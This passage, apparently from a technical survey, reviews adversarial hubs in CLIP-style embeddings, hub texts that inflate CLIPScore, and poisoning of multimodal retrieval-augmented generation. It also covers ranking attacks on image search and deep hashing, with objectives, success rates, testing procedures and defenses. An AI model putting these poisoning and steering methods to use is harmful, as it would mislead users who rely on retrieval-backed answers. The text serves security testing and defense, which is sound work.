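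By the square-root rule, a perfect hub for random images would have an average similarity of about 0.54 to them. Genuine matches between images can easily exceed that. In the test by Dou and colleagues described earlier, a photograph of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to a generated picture of one. The comparison is rough, because photographs of birds are probably more similar to each other than random images are.

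The high R@10 values for image queries are less alarming given the small gallery, which holds only 200 photographs, one for each species. The top ten cover 5% of it, equivalent to the top 250 in the MS COCO gallery. A hub made from a bird photograph is also a correct answer to queries for its own species. With the OpenCLIP ViT, an R@1 of 4.1% corresponds to about 235 of the 5,724 queries, and up to about 28 of those could be legitimate matches. Making the hub from a picture that is irrelevant to every query avoids this problem.

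### Hubs aimed at one subject

A universal hub is easy to notice, since users see the same picture whatever they search for. An attacker can instead average only the queries about one subject, which produces a concept-specific hub. Zhang and colleagues defined subjects in two ways. For word-based hubs, they took 100 words for visual concepts and averaged all the captions that contained each word. For cluster-based hubs, they divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters by the position of their embeddings, so "mountain climbing" and "camping" could be in the same cluster without having a word in common.

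| Hub on ImageBind | R@1, intended queries | R@10, intended queries | R@1, unrelated queries | R@10, unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Cluster-based hubs cause many collateral retrievals, though Zhang and colleagues call them a modest trade-off. A hub ranks first for 8.6% of the captions outside its cluster, or about 2,150 captions. A cluster has 25 captions on average, so the hub captures more than 80 unrelated queries for every intended one. It is a far stronger hub than any natural one on ImageBind, and an operator who counts how often each item ranks first could notice it. Papers should report collateral retrievals as a count as well as a percentage.

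The word-based result is hard to reconcile with the geometry. Universal hubs rank first for 85% of all captions, so they presumably also do well on captions containing "dog". By the argument above, the centroid of the "dog" captions is an even better target for those captions, but the word-based hubs ranked first for only 28.6% of their intended queries. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. The low collateral figures may show that these hubs were weak rather than precise. The hubs reached the top five for 53.5% of intended queries, but their median rank, apparently averaged over the words, was 50.8, so the hubs for some words must have done badly.

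The tests of concept-specific hubs also appear to use the same captions to build a hub and to evaluate it, whereas a universal hub was tested on thousands of captions that weren't used to build it. Concept-specific hubs are still worth testing carefully, partly because score adjustments that suppress universal hubs are much less effective against them.

### When the attacker has to guess the queries

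An attacker outside the system may have no sample of real queries. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by building hubs from the texts of other datasets and testing them on MS COCO captions. Each cell gives R@1.

| Source of the sample texts | Universal | Word-based | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |

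Universal hubs lost more than half their strength even with the most similar source, because a centroid of bird descriptions is a poor substitute for the centroid of everyday captions. Still, a hub with an R@1 of 4.8% ranked first in 1,200 searches, about 12 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

Concept-specific hubs lost much less. An attacker building one has to guess only how people describe one subject. The cluster-based results are better evidence than the 100% in the previous table, because the hubs were built and tested on different texts. The separation isn't complete, though, because the researchers formed the clusters from both datasets together, which uses some information about the target queries. The word-based hubs built from AudioCaps and MSR-VTT also did better than those built from MS COCO's own captions, which is further reason to doubt the 28.6%. That comparison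 isn't exact, since the word-based tests covered only words that both datasets share.

### When the attacker doesn't have the encoder

For transfer attacks, Zhang and colleagues made hubs on three of their four encoders and tested them on the fourth. For query attacks, they used the adapted Square Attack from the illusion tests, with the centroid as the target and up to 100,000 queries per hub.

| Target encoder | Transfer, R@1 | Query attack, R@1 | Query attack, R@10 |
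|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 76.2% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 23.4% |

The two high transfer rates come from ImageBind and the OpenCLIP ViT, which are related models. Their almost identical scores on the clean gallery suggest that they use the same image encoder. If so, these are practically white-box results. Concept-specific hubs made on ImageBind also worked almost equally well on OpenCLIP, with an R@1 of 26.1% for word-based hubs and 100% for cluster-based ones.

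The failure on AudioCLIP is more surprising, because illusions made on the ViT and the ResNet-50 together had fooled its classifier 90% of the time. Ranking first among 5,000 images for unrelated captions is harder than fooling a classifier, but the choice of surrogates may also have contributed. The three surrogates had equal weight, so ImageBind and the ViT, which belong to the same family, made up two thirds of the loss, while the ResNet-50, the only one closely related to AudioCLIP, made up a third. Giving each family of encoders equal weight would be a fairer test of the worst case.

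The query attack worked to some extent on every encoder. On ImageBind, its hubs ranked first for an average of 0.7% of searches, or about 175, still more than the strongest natural hub. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many of these hubs must have done worse than the natural one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an example image-search application from Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database. They describe its encoder as a proprietary variant of CLIP. Their only surrogate for it was the OpenCLIP ViT. With the 200 bird photographs as the gallery, the hub had an R@1 of 7.5%, an R@3 of 21.4% and an R@5 of 31.7%. A random item would appear first for about 0.5% of queries and in the top five for about 2.5%, so the attack transferred. Zhang and colleagues call the result comparable to the simulated tests, but white-box hubs on the OpenCLIP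 ViT had an R@5 of 61.0%, almost twice as high.

The application was also an unusual target because it ranked the correct species first for only 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for the OpenCLIP ViT, so the hub had weaker matches to outrank. The test used image queries and a small gallery, so it doesn't establish what a hub would do in a commercial system that millions of people search with text.

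### Earlier hubs in music and image search

Hoedt and colleagues had already made adversarial hubs in the FM4 Soundpark music recommender, using a method they credit to a 2021 paper by Prinz, Flexer and Widmer. The recommender summarizes each song as a statistical distribution of sound features, without a neural encoder, and measures how much two distributions differ. The attack added faint noise to a song to move it toward the nearest existing hub, and stopped once the song appeared in 25 recommendation lists. It succeeded for 2,206 of the 5,000 songs (44.1%), which appeared in 42 lists on average. That average is less than 1% of the catalogue, but it doesn't estimate how many lists a song could reach, because the attack stopped early.

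Zhang and colleagues object that this attack is incompatible with neural encoders and assumes that the attacker already has access to natural hubs. The objection about hubs is sound, and using a centroid removes the need for a hub to imitate. The objection about encoders applies more to the system that was attacked than to the method, since gradient descent toward a chosen target also works on neural encoders.

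A closer precedent is the work of Zhu, Ning and colleagues, in *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2022. They used CLIP to make a "most retrievable image" that appears for many unrelated texts, with a disguised advertisement for dog treats as an example. For a set of keywords Kᵢ, they maximize the smallest similarity,

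max over x′ of minᵢ cos(f(x′), g(Kᵢ))

where x′ is the altered image. This objective keeps working on the keyword that the image matches worst, whereas the centroid lets a hub give up on unusual queries if it gains more elsewhere. An attacker who wants as many searches as possible would probably prefer the average, and one who has a fixed list of keywords the minimum.

Zhu and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255, and a gallery of 123,287 MS COCO images. Their images ranked first for every keyword in the set. For full captions, R@1 was 88.6% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 41.7% with its ViT-B/32. R@10 with the ViT-B/32 was 70.9%. These hubs had about 25 times as many competitors as those of Zhang and colleagues, so a large gallery alone offers little protection. Both papers found a ResNet-50 easier to attack than a ViT.

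These results depended strongly on the quality of the optimizer. In a test with 11 Paris landmarks as queries, an optimizer that adjusts its own step size ranked the image first for over 80% of them, while ordinary projected gradient descent did so for less than 15% with the same budget and number of iterations. JPEG compression reduced the basic attack's top-ten rate on ImageNet from 100% to 0.4%. Adding noise and randomly resized, padded copies to the optimization raised the rate after compression to 60.1%.

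By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' "least retrievable images" are meant to stay out of search results. The optimization minimizes an image's largest similarity to a set of ordinary texts and can also tie the image to a secret keyword such as "aq1wert". In the tests, these images never appeared in the top 50 for ordinary queries, but ranked first for the secret keyword at least 97% of the time. They present this as a way to share a photograph without making it searchable, but they knew the encoder's weights, which the owner of a photograph usually doesn't.

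Zhang and colleagues claim the first cross-modal attack on modern embedding-based retrieval that can turn any data into a hub for many queries, although Zhu and colleagues had done essentially this with images two years earlier. The later paper extends the attack to sound, compares it with natural hubs, measures collateral retrievals, and tests unfamiliar queries and encoders. Only some of these additions were new.

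### A single text that matches thousands of images

Hubs can also be texts, in systems where the query is an image and the gallery holds captions or documents. Text is harder to optimize because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found such texts in three stages:

1. They averaged the normalized embeddings of the images in MS COCO's validation set, which gives the best possible hub vector by the same argument as before.
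2. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, had it generate 4,096 texts from the hub vector and kept the best one.
3. They replaced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping several of the best versions.

The method needs only embeddings, not weights, but it takes a lot of computation because it tries the whole vocabulary for every replacement. For one version of CLIP, the last stage replaced tokens 382 times and took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*, had used a similar approach to find one text that a translation quality metric rated above real machine translations.

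The resulting text is mostly gibberish. The shortest published example reads "photo taken using dnskarchivesdgs unparalleled". CLIPScore rates a caption's quality by multiplying its cosine with the image by 2.5. With CLIP ViT-B/32 on MS COCO, the hub text averaged 0.842 (a cosine of 0.34) and captions written by people averaged 0.759 (a cosine of 0.30). The hub text scored higher than the human caption for 78.6% of images. Its average was higher with all ten encoders tested on MS COCO, but with only five of the ten on nocaps, a dataset of less familiar subjects. People who use CLIPScore to select training data or compare captioning systems are therefore exposed to the same weakness as people who run search systems.

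One copy of the hub text reduced search accuracy less than an image hub did. With ViT-B/32, the share of MS COCO images whose top result was a correct caption fell from 50.5% to 44.2%. The largest drop, from 70.4% to 41.1%, was with DFN5B, a large encoder and the most accurate of those tested. These drops count only the cases where the hub displaced a correct caption, so the share of images for which the hub itself ranked first (its R@1) is probably higher. A random caption had no effect.

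The researchers then inserted 1,000 copies of the hub, as a spammer might. The share of correct captions that ranked in the top 1,000 fell from 99.0% to 52.2% with ViT-B/32, and from 99.7% to 24.2% with DFN5B. Identical copies have identical scores, so they push every lower-scoring caption out of the top 1,000. The test therefore also measures how many correct captions the hub outranks, which is about 48% for ViT-B/32. That is far below the 78.6% in the caption test on the same dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

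An operator can remove the copies by deleting duplicates. To catch a single copy, the operator has to check the text itself, and Deguchi and colleagues suggest using a second encoder or a language model that flags unnatural wording. Such a filter takes computing time for every document, and a strict one would also remove genuine documents full of technical terms or new words. A text filter can't detect an image hub, because the picture still looks like the one the attacker started from.

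## Testing retrieval-augmented generation that reads images

An ordinary search shows a top-ranked hub directly to the user, but retrieval-augmented generation passes it to a generator, the model that writes the answer, which may ignore it. A poisoned item therefore succeeds only if the system retrieves it and the generator follows it.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, took both conditions from PoisonedRAG, an attack on text-only systems, and restated them for collections of image-text pairs. For a query Q, a poisoned pair P and an attacker's answer A, they require

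sim(f(Q), f(P)) > sim(f(Q), f(D)) for every genuine pair D

VLM(Q, P) = A

where f is the embedding function and VLM is the vision-language model that writes the answer. Neither formula matches a working system exactly. If the system passes k items to the generator, a single poisoned item can rank behind k − 1 genuine ones and still get through. The second formula gives the generator the poisoned pair alone, but in practice the generator may also receive genuine pairs that contradict it.

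### Measuring each stage separately

An attack can fail at any stage, and the final answers alone don't show where it failed. A tester can find out in five steps:

1. Run the test questions on the clean system. Record how many answers are correct and how many already match the attacker's answer.
2. Add the poisoned item and record how often the retriever puts it among its candidates.
3. If the system has a reranker (a slower model that reads each candidate together with the question and reorders the list), record how often the item survives into the final selection.
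4. Place the item in the generator's context by hand, along with the usual number of other items, and record how often the answer matches the attacker's.
5. Run the whole system and compare the result with the product of the rates from steps 2 to 4.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, give all the figures needed for an example. They edited a detail in a relevant picture so that it supported a wrong answer, then added the picture to a collection of 30,000 photographs. A CLIP retriever ranked the edited picture first for 66.75% of the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the picture directly, it gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time. The system had no reranker and passed on only the top image, so the estimate for the whole system is

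0.6675 × 0.695 ≈ 46.4%

They measured 46.35%. The same calculation comes within about two percentage points of the lowest and highest rates reported for each of the six generators they tested. Adding a reranker that kept the picture 80% of the time would lower the estimate to 0.6675 × 0.80 × 0.695, or about 37%.

### When the rates don't multiply

The product leaves out wrong answers that the poisoned item didn't cause. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, paired false captions with a blank image, which the retriever never selected. The system still gave the attacker's answer to 4.8% of the questions, or 8.8% with a reranker, where multiplication predicts zero. If r is the retrieval rate, s the share that survives reranking, g the generator's rate and b this background rate, the full formula is

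P(attacker's answer) = r·s·g + (1 − r·s)·b

In one of their tests, 60.8% of the poisoned items reached the generator and 47.2% of the answers were the attacker's. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that the generator followed the poisoned item 78% of the time when it received one. If it also gave the attacker's answer 8.8% of the time without receiving the item (b = 8.8%), the estimate falls to 72%.

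Multiplication can also give the wrong result if g is measured on different items from those that reach the generator. If retrieval and generation each succeed for half the items, the whole attack could succeed for anywhere from none to half of them, depending on how much the two halves overlap. For the unperturbed images in Ha and colleagues' test, the formula gives a g of about 54% when the retriever alone chose the item and about 74% when the reranker chose it. The same model, LLaVA, reranked the items and wrote the answers, so it had already judged the second group relevant. Each group has only about 50 images, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

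Some published scores aren't stage success rates. *One Pic is All it Takes*, which attacks systems that store document pages as screenshots, scores generation by the average similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's text. Images optimized on other models still scored about 0.46, because right and wrong answers to the same question resemble each other. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates almost no effect. When the attacker's text was a refusal to reply, the score indicating no effect was about zero.

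Liu and colleagues' generation rate measures the whole system, including retrieval, so multiplying it by the retrieval rate would count retrieval twice. Their retrieval rate appears to be the share of the three retrieved items that are poisoned. It fell to exactly 0.33 when they left only one poisoned pair per question, yet the attacker's answer still appeared for 54% of the questions on one dataset and 78% on the other.

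Running the whole system can also reveal errors in the measurements. The universal attack in *One Pic is All it Takes* made the generator produce the intended refusal almost word for word whenever the attack image was in the context. As noted earlier, GME and ColPali never ranked that image first, so a system that passes only the top-ranked page to the generator should have been unaffected. The paper gives an end-to-end score of 0.00 for GME, as expected, but 0.98 for ColPali, which is incompatible with its own retrieval results.

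### How the main attacks compare

In the attacks on single questions, the attacker knows what the user will ask. The attacks differ much more in how much access the attacker has to the models and in what the attacker may add.

| Attack | Access to the models | Items injected | Retriever and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, one question | None, or the retriever's weights | 1 image-text pair per question | CLIP ViT-L; 125 MultimodalQA questions | Attacker's answer: 22% without access, 57% with it |
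| Ha and colleagues, all questions | The retriever's weights, or all weights | 5 pairs in total, or 1 | As above | Correct answers: from 59% to 9% or 10% |
| Liu and colleagues, copied image | None | 5 pairs per question | CLIP-SF; 50 questions, 481,782 pairs | Attacker's answer: 98% |
| Liu and colleagues, perturbed image | The retriever's weights | 5 pairs per question | As above | Attacker's answer: 90% |
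| *One Pic is All it Takes*, one question | All weights | 1 page image | CLIP, ColPali or GME; 1,000 pages | Image ranked first in 40% to 100% of runs |
| Liang and colleagues | None | 1 image per question | CLIP, SigLIP or Qwen3-VL-Embedding; 30,000 photographs | Attacker's answer: 46% to 61% |

Ha and colleagues call their attacks local if they aim at one question and global if they aim at all of them. For a local attack, they asked a language model for a wrong answer and a matching caption, and had an image generator draw the caption. With access to the retriever, they also perturbed the picture to bring it closer to the question. The global attack is a hub, and it starts from random noise instead of an ordinary picture, so a person reviewing uploads would probably notice it. These are the results with LLaVA as the generator and no reranker:

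| Data and attack | Poisoned items retrieved | Original items retrieved, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, local, no access | 36.0% | 83.2%, 53.6% | 59.2%, 41.6% |
| MultimodalQA, local, retriever access | 88.8% | 83.2%, 8.8% | 59.2%, 11.2% |
| MultimodalQA, global, 5 pairs | no figure | 83.2%, 1.6% | 59.2%, 8.8% |
| MultimodalQA, global, 1 pair, full access | no figure | 83.2%, 5.6% | 59.2%, 9.6% |
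| WebQA, local, no access | 58.1% | 60.3%, 50.5% | 26.0%, 21.2% |
| WebQA, local, retriever access | 99.8% | 60.3%, 10.9% | 26.0%, 16.0% |
| WebQA, global, 5 pairs | no figure | 60.3%, 0.0% | 26.0%, 13.4% |
| WebQA, global, 1 pair, full access | no figure | 60.3%, 44.9% | 26.0%, 0.4% |

The last two rows show that an operator can't tell how much an attack harms answers from how many genuine items are still retrieved. Five poisoned pairs removed every genuine item from the WebQA results, but the generator still gave half as many correct answers as before. A single pair left most genuine items in the results but eliminated almost all the correct answers, because its image also steered the generator. Ha and colleagues conclude that five pairs made with retriever access do more damage than one made with full access. That is true of retrieval on both datasets, but not of the answers on WebQA.

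The test of reranking against the global attack was also too easy for the attacker. The retriever passed on five candidates and the attacker had injected five, so the reranker rarely had a genuine item to choose. The attack that used a single image-text pair, made with full access to the models, was less reliable. When LLaVA did the reranking and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, accuracy on MultimodalQA fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%, even though the attacker had optimized the image against both models. Using different models for reranking and answering may make this attack harder, though accuracy on WebQA still fell by about half or more.

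Liu and colleagues tested queries that each consist of a photograph and a question. The simpler attack copies the user's photograph, puts the question at the start of the accompanying text and adds a false description. They call this a "no-box" attack because it needs no access to the models, but it does need the exact photograph that the user will submit. That may be realistic for a well-known product picture but is much less so for a private photograph. The other version generates an image that matches the false description and perturbs it by up to 32/255. When the question was left out of this version's text, the attacker's answer appeared for 32% of the questions on the InfoSeek dataset instead of 94%. In both versions the text contains the false answer, so the results don't show that an image alone can mislead the generator.

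*One Pic is All it Takes* attacks with an image alone, perturbed by at most 8/255. When the image targeted a single question, it always ranked first with CLIP. It ranked first in 40% to 60% of runs with ColPali and in 60% to 80% with GME, and it was nearly always in the top five. ColPali and GME are therefore vulnerable to a targeted attack, although they resisted the universal one. Each percentage comes from only five starting images, so 60% means three successes.

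### Why an edited image can succeed where a perturbed one fails

A perturbation exploits how a particular model's weights respond, as the transfer tests on encoders showed. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, images optimized on other retrievers and generators never ranked in the top five. Images that Gemini 2.5 Flash generated from a written request ranked first in 60% to 100% of runs, because they visibly contained relevant words. However, they had little effect on the answers. GPT-5's images steered the answers better but ranked first in at most 40% of runs.

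Vis-Poison avoids this trade-off by starting from a genuine picture that is already relevant. A multimodal language model plans the smallest change that would make the wrong answer true, an image editor applies it, and the language model checks the result. An embedding mostly reflects what a picture shows as a whole, so changing the number of a rooster's toes barely changes it. The toes matter only when the generator uses the picture to answer a question about them. In 98.9% of 180 sampled pairs, the embeddings of the original and edited pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

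The same explanation applies to systems that search by automatic captions, since a caption rarely mentions the toes. In the collection of 30,000 COCO photographs, the edited picture ranked first for 57% to 80% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the captions. Better retrieval doesn't protect against this, because the picture is relevant. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model, ranked it first for 84% of the questions, compared with 67% for CLIP.

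Ha and colleagues' results support this account, although they present the results as evidence that perturbed images transfer. On OpenCLIP, images perturbed for CLIP reached the generator for 52.8% of the questions. The same kind of generated image reached it for 44.8% without any perturbation, so most of the apparent transfer came from plausible content. With Qwen-VL-Chat as both reranker and generator, and no captions for the reranker, perturbed and unperturbed images led to the attacker's answer equally often (38.4%).

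Generators also tend to answer from a picture even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Averaged over six models, an edited picture produced the attacker's answer for 62.4% of the questions that the model had answered correctly without a picture. Over all questions, color changes succeeded most often (86.9%) and changes to the arrangement of objects least often (53.9%).

The end-to-end rates for Vis-Poison probably overstate the danger to a collection that also holds the genuine pictures. The questions came from WebQA, but the other pictures came from general photograph collections, so the edited picture apparently never competed with the genuine one it was made from. The rates also leave out the 27% of attempts in which the first edit failed the check. The same model, Gemma 4-31B, approved the edits and judged the final answers, so any bias it has would affect both steps.

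A defense that looks only for perturbations will find none in such a picture. Liang and colleagues ran TruFor, a detector of forged images, on 180 edited pictures, and it blocked 3.9% of them. The mean score was 0.11, far below the detector's threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested purification. It reduced the success of their perturbed images by 66 percentage points, but reduced that of their copied images, which contain no perturbation, by only 4 points.

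An operator therefore also has to check whether a picture is true. The operator could compare each new picture with its nearest neighbors in the collection and have a person review pairs that differ in a detail. None of these studies tested this check, and it can help only if the collection already holds the original. Tests for perturbations are still useful against hubs, which can be retrieved for many unrelated queries, whereas an edited picture can mislead only people who ask about its subject.

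### How the tested defenses performed

| Defense | Attack | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Ha and colleagues, perturbed | Poisoned item reaches the generator | 88.8% | 60.8% to 74.4% |
| Reranking | Ha and colleagues, unperturbed | Poisoned item reaches the generator | 36.0% | 43.2% to 55.2% |
| Paraphrased question | Ha and colleagues, perturbed | Attacker's answer | 56.8% | 51.2% |
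| Paraphrased question | Liu and colleagues, perturbed | Attacker's answer | 94% | 74% |
| Paraphrased question | Liu and colleagues, copied | Attacker's answer | 98% | 95% |
| Removing identical images | Liu and colleagues, copied | Attacker's answer | 98% | 54% |
| Three images instead of one | Liang and colleagues | Attacker's answer | 70.6% | 63.1% |

The reranking figures are for LLaVA, and the higher one in each range is for a reranker that was also given the captions. A reranker scores pictures by what they show, which removes part of the advantage that a perturbation gives. It also considers five candidates instead of one, so a plausible fake ranked below first can still be selected. An operator who tests a reranker only on perturbed images would see an improvement and miss the increase for unperturbed ones.

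Paraphrasing the question has little effect because it preserves the meaning, so the embedding presumably stays close to the original's. The larger drop for Liu and colleagues' perturbed images occurred only on InfoSeek. On OVEN, their other dataset, the success rate fell from 88% to 87%.

Ha and colleagues tested whether the CLIP similarity between an image and its caption could expose poisoned pairs. A threshold that would reject 5% of genuine pairs caught none of the poisoned ones. The local attacks could be expected to pass, because an image generator had drawn each picture from its caption. A second detector, which looked for unnatural text or signs of perturbation, caught between 3.2% and 10.4%, compared with 5% for flagging items at random. Liang and colleagues instead captioned their edited pictures automatically and checked the captions for malicious instructions and false claims.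 This blocked only 22.8%, because most captions left out the altered detail.

Retrieving more items weakens an attack that wasn't designed for it. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, retrieving five pages instead of one reduced the single-question attack's score on CLIP from 1.00 to about zero. Optimizing the attack with five pages in the context brought the score back up to 0.57, but didn't help against ColPali or GME. Attackers can also add more items. With five poisoned pairs per question, the success of Liu and colleagues' perturbed images dropped sharply once the system retrieved more than five, but with ten pairs it stayed near 100% at every setting they tried. We can infer little from the small drop for Vis-Poison about collections that hold good evidence, because the two extra images were probably irrelevant to the question. A tester should repeat that comparison with the genuine picture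 among the three retrieved images.

*One Pic is All it Takes* also used vision-language models to judge whether the retrieved page and the answer suited the question. Two of the three judges gave the attacks scores near zero, so those judges could have flagged the attacks. Images optimized to fool a particular judge scored 0.79 or more with that judge but didn't fool the others. These results support the conclusion that a judge fails against an attacker who knows which model it is, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that judges don't improve robustness.

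Several defenses also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In a test with 20 questions, Liu and colleagues retrieved items using only the query's image. This lowered the success rate of their perturbed attack from 95% to 60%, but it lowered accuracy without an attack from 95% to 35%. Purifying all 335,135 images in OVEN took about 23 hours on four large GPUs and reduced accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%.

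### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of the four studies of image poisoning reports an embedding attack on images against a system in real use. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* describes EchoLeak, the best-known incident with an enterprise assistant, as a poisoned email that extracted sensitive data without any action by the user, so that attack relied on instructions in text rather than an image. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because an operator who found a wrong answer based on an edited picture could easily mistake it for an ordinary error in the source.

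The published tests also cover few kinds of data: encyclopedic questions, everyday photographs, and pages about artificial intelligence and restaurant companies' sustainability. Liu and colleagues say attacks could lead to false medical diagnoses, but none of the four studies tested a medical system. The published rates may not apply to such a system, because its retriever may be better or worse at telling scans apart, and its generator may rely on them more or less. Liang and colleagues cite MM-MEPA, a 2026 attack that changes only an image's metadata, so testers should cover every field that the retriever or generator reads.

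## Testing image search and hash-based retrieval

Many image-search systems don't handle text. In content-based image retrieval, a single encoder embeds both the user's picture and the gallery, and the system returns the nearest pictures. Shops use it to find similar products, and rights holders use it to check whether someone has copied a design. An altered picture has no modality gap to cross, and universal hubs rarely rank first, so most research has studied attacks on chosen queries or chosen items. The methods still apply to current systems, but the scores often don't, because much of this research dates from 2019 to 2023 and used encoders that are now old.

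### From a picture to a ranking

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, divide the encoding into four steps:

1. Resize the picture so that its longer side has a fixed length.
2. Pass it through a convolutional network, which produces a grid of features.
3. Merge the grid into one vector, for example by taking the maximum or the average of each feature. This is pooling.
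4. Whiten the vector, which means centering and rescaling it so that no few directions dominate the comparison.

A tester has to reproduce all four, since an attack made for one version of a step may fail on another.

A query can have many correct results, so these papers usually report mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of average precision over all queries. To compute average precision for one query, we find the fraction of results that are correct up to and including each correct result, then average these fractions. If a query has two correct pictures, ranked 1st and 3rd, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If an attack pushes them to 10th and 20th, it falls to (1/10 + 2/20) / 2, or 0.10.

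### Moving an item up or down for chosen queries

An attacker can alter either a gallery item or a query. A seller might alter a product photograph to make it rank higher, and a company that relays users' pictures to a search engine might alter the queries. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, studied both. To raise an item c for a set of queries q, they minimize

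L(δ) = Σ_q Σ_x max(0, d(q, c + δ) − d(q, x))

where x runs over the other gallery items and d is the distance between embeddings. Suppose the item is 0.9 from a query and three rivals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 away. The loss is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5, and it reaches zero once the item is at least as close as every rival. Exchanging the two distances gives the loss for lowering an item. Unlike the centroid method for hubs, this attack needs a sample of the gallery.

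Altering a query can spoil the whole list of results, which the user would notice. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the five most relevant of the other results near the top.

The table gives their results on photographs of products from eBay. Each figure is an item's average position in the gallery, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is less than 3/255 and 0.06 is about 15/255.

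| Attack | No attack | Ordinary model, 0.01 | Ordinary model, 0.06 | Defended model, 0.01 | Defended model, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an item for 1 query | 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Raise an item for 10 queries | 50% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 9.7% |
| Lower an item for 1 query | 2% | 99.7% | 100% | 66.4% | 97.3% |
| Alter a query to raise 1 item | 50% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 6.9% |
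| Alter a query to lower 1 item | 0.5% | 54.9% | 73.8% | 26.7% | 51.4% |

These percentages are less alarming for search than they look. The test gallery has about 60,500 pictures, so a position of 2.6% is about 1,570th place. Only the attack on a single query, whose position rounds to 0.0%, put the item within roughly the top 30. A few very low rankings can also worsen the average even when the item often ranks first, so a tester should report R@k as well.

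The attack that lowers an item's ranking succeeded almost completely, but it requires the attacker to control the picture being demoted. This is realistic for someone trying to hide their own picture from a search, but much less so for a seller trying to demote a competitor.

Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training to produce the defended model. They first trained directly on their ranking attacks, but the training loss diverged. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) likewise reports that the model collapses when adversarial training for classifiers is applied directly to ranking. Zhou and colleagues instead trained on pictures altered so that their embeddings moved as far as possible from the originals, in any direction. This works against all the attacks at once, because each has to move an embedding.

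The defense lowered R@1 on unaltered product pictures from 63.1% to 46.4%. With the defense, an attack at 0.01 left the item at around 4,500th place instead of near the top, but an attack at 0.06 raised it to about 60th. These ranks probably overstate the defense's strength, since the attacks on product pictures ran for only 10 to 20 iterations.

The attacks also transferred weakly. In a test on handwritten digits, altered items moved up the search ranking from 50% to 2.1% (0% is the top) on the network used to make them, but only to 31.3% on a ResNet-18.

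### A query that looks like something else

Tolias and colleagues asked whether a picture of a flower could return the search results for a tower. Their purpose was privacy, because a user could search for a sensitive photograph without showing it to the search company. For an ordinary picture c (the carrier) and a hidden target picture t, they look for the picture x that minimizes

L(x) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(t)) + λ‖x − c‖²

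The first part brings the picture's embedding to the target's, and the second keeps the picture close to the carrier. When the attacker knew the whole system, the disguised queries scored a MAP of 41.3% on a set of Paris landmarks, exactly the same as the hidden pictures. The table shows how the score changed when one part of the system differed from the attacker's copy. The version of the attack varies between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

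| Difference from the attacker's copy | MAP, hidden picture | MAP, disguised query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Different pooling | 32.9% | 28.5% |
| Whitening added | 47.5% | 47.3% |
| Pictures reduced to 512 pixels | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| The same, with blurring during the attack | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Unfamiliar network (VGG16) | 54.0% | 6.6% |

Resizing removes or distorts the fine detail that carries the perturbation. It is a weak defense, though, because an attacker can blur the picture during optimization, which forces the attack to rely on coarser changes, or optimize for several sizes together. The attack failed almost completely on the unfamiliar network, although the attacker had optimized the picture on two others.

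These disguises had no fixed perturbation budget. In most experiments λ was 0, and in one of these the average distortion was 0.0177. If that is the mean squared change per pixel value, as the paper's normalization implies, the typical change was about 34/255, twice the usual maximum for illusions. At λ = 10 the typical change fell to about 7/255, but the cosine with the target also fell, from 0.99 to 0.77. A tester who wants comparable results should set a budget and report both the distortion and the cosine.

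The disguised image can also reveal the picture it hides. When one version of the attack matched the network's whole feature grid instead of the pooled vector, Tolias and colleagues could reconstruct the hidden picture from the features. Matching only the distribution of each feature's values avoided this.

### How deep hashing shortens embeddings

Large galleries are expensive to store and compare as full vectors. Hashing replaces each vector with a short binary code. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes 4,096 bytes at four bytes per number, while a 64-bit code takes 8. *DiffHash* (2025) traces the field from hand-designed rules, such as locality-sensitive hashing, to deep hashing, in which a neural network learns the codes. The network f outputs K numbers for an image, and the system keeps only their signs:

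h = sign(f(x)), with every bit equal to +1 or −1

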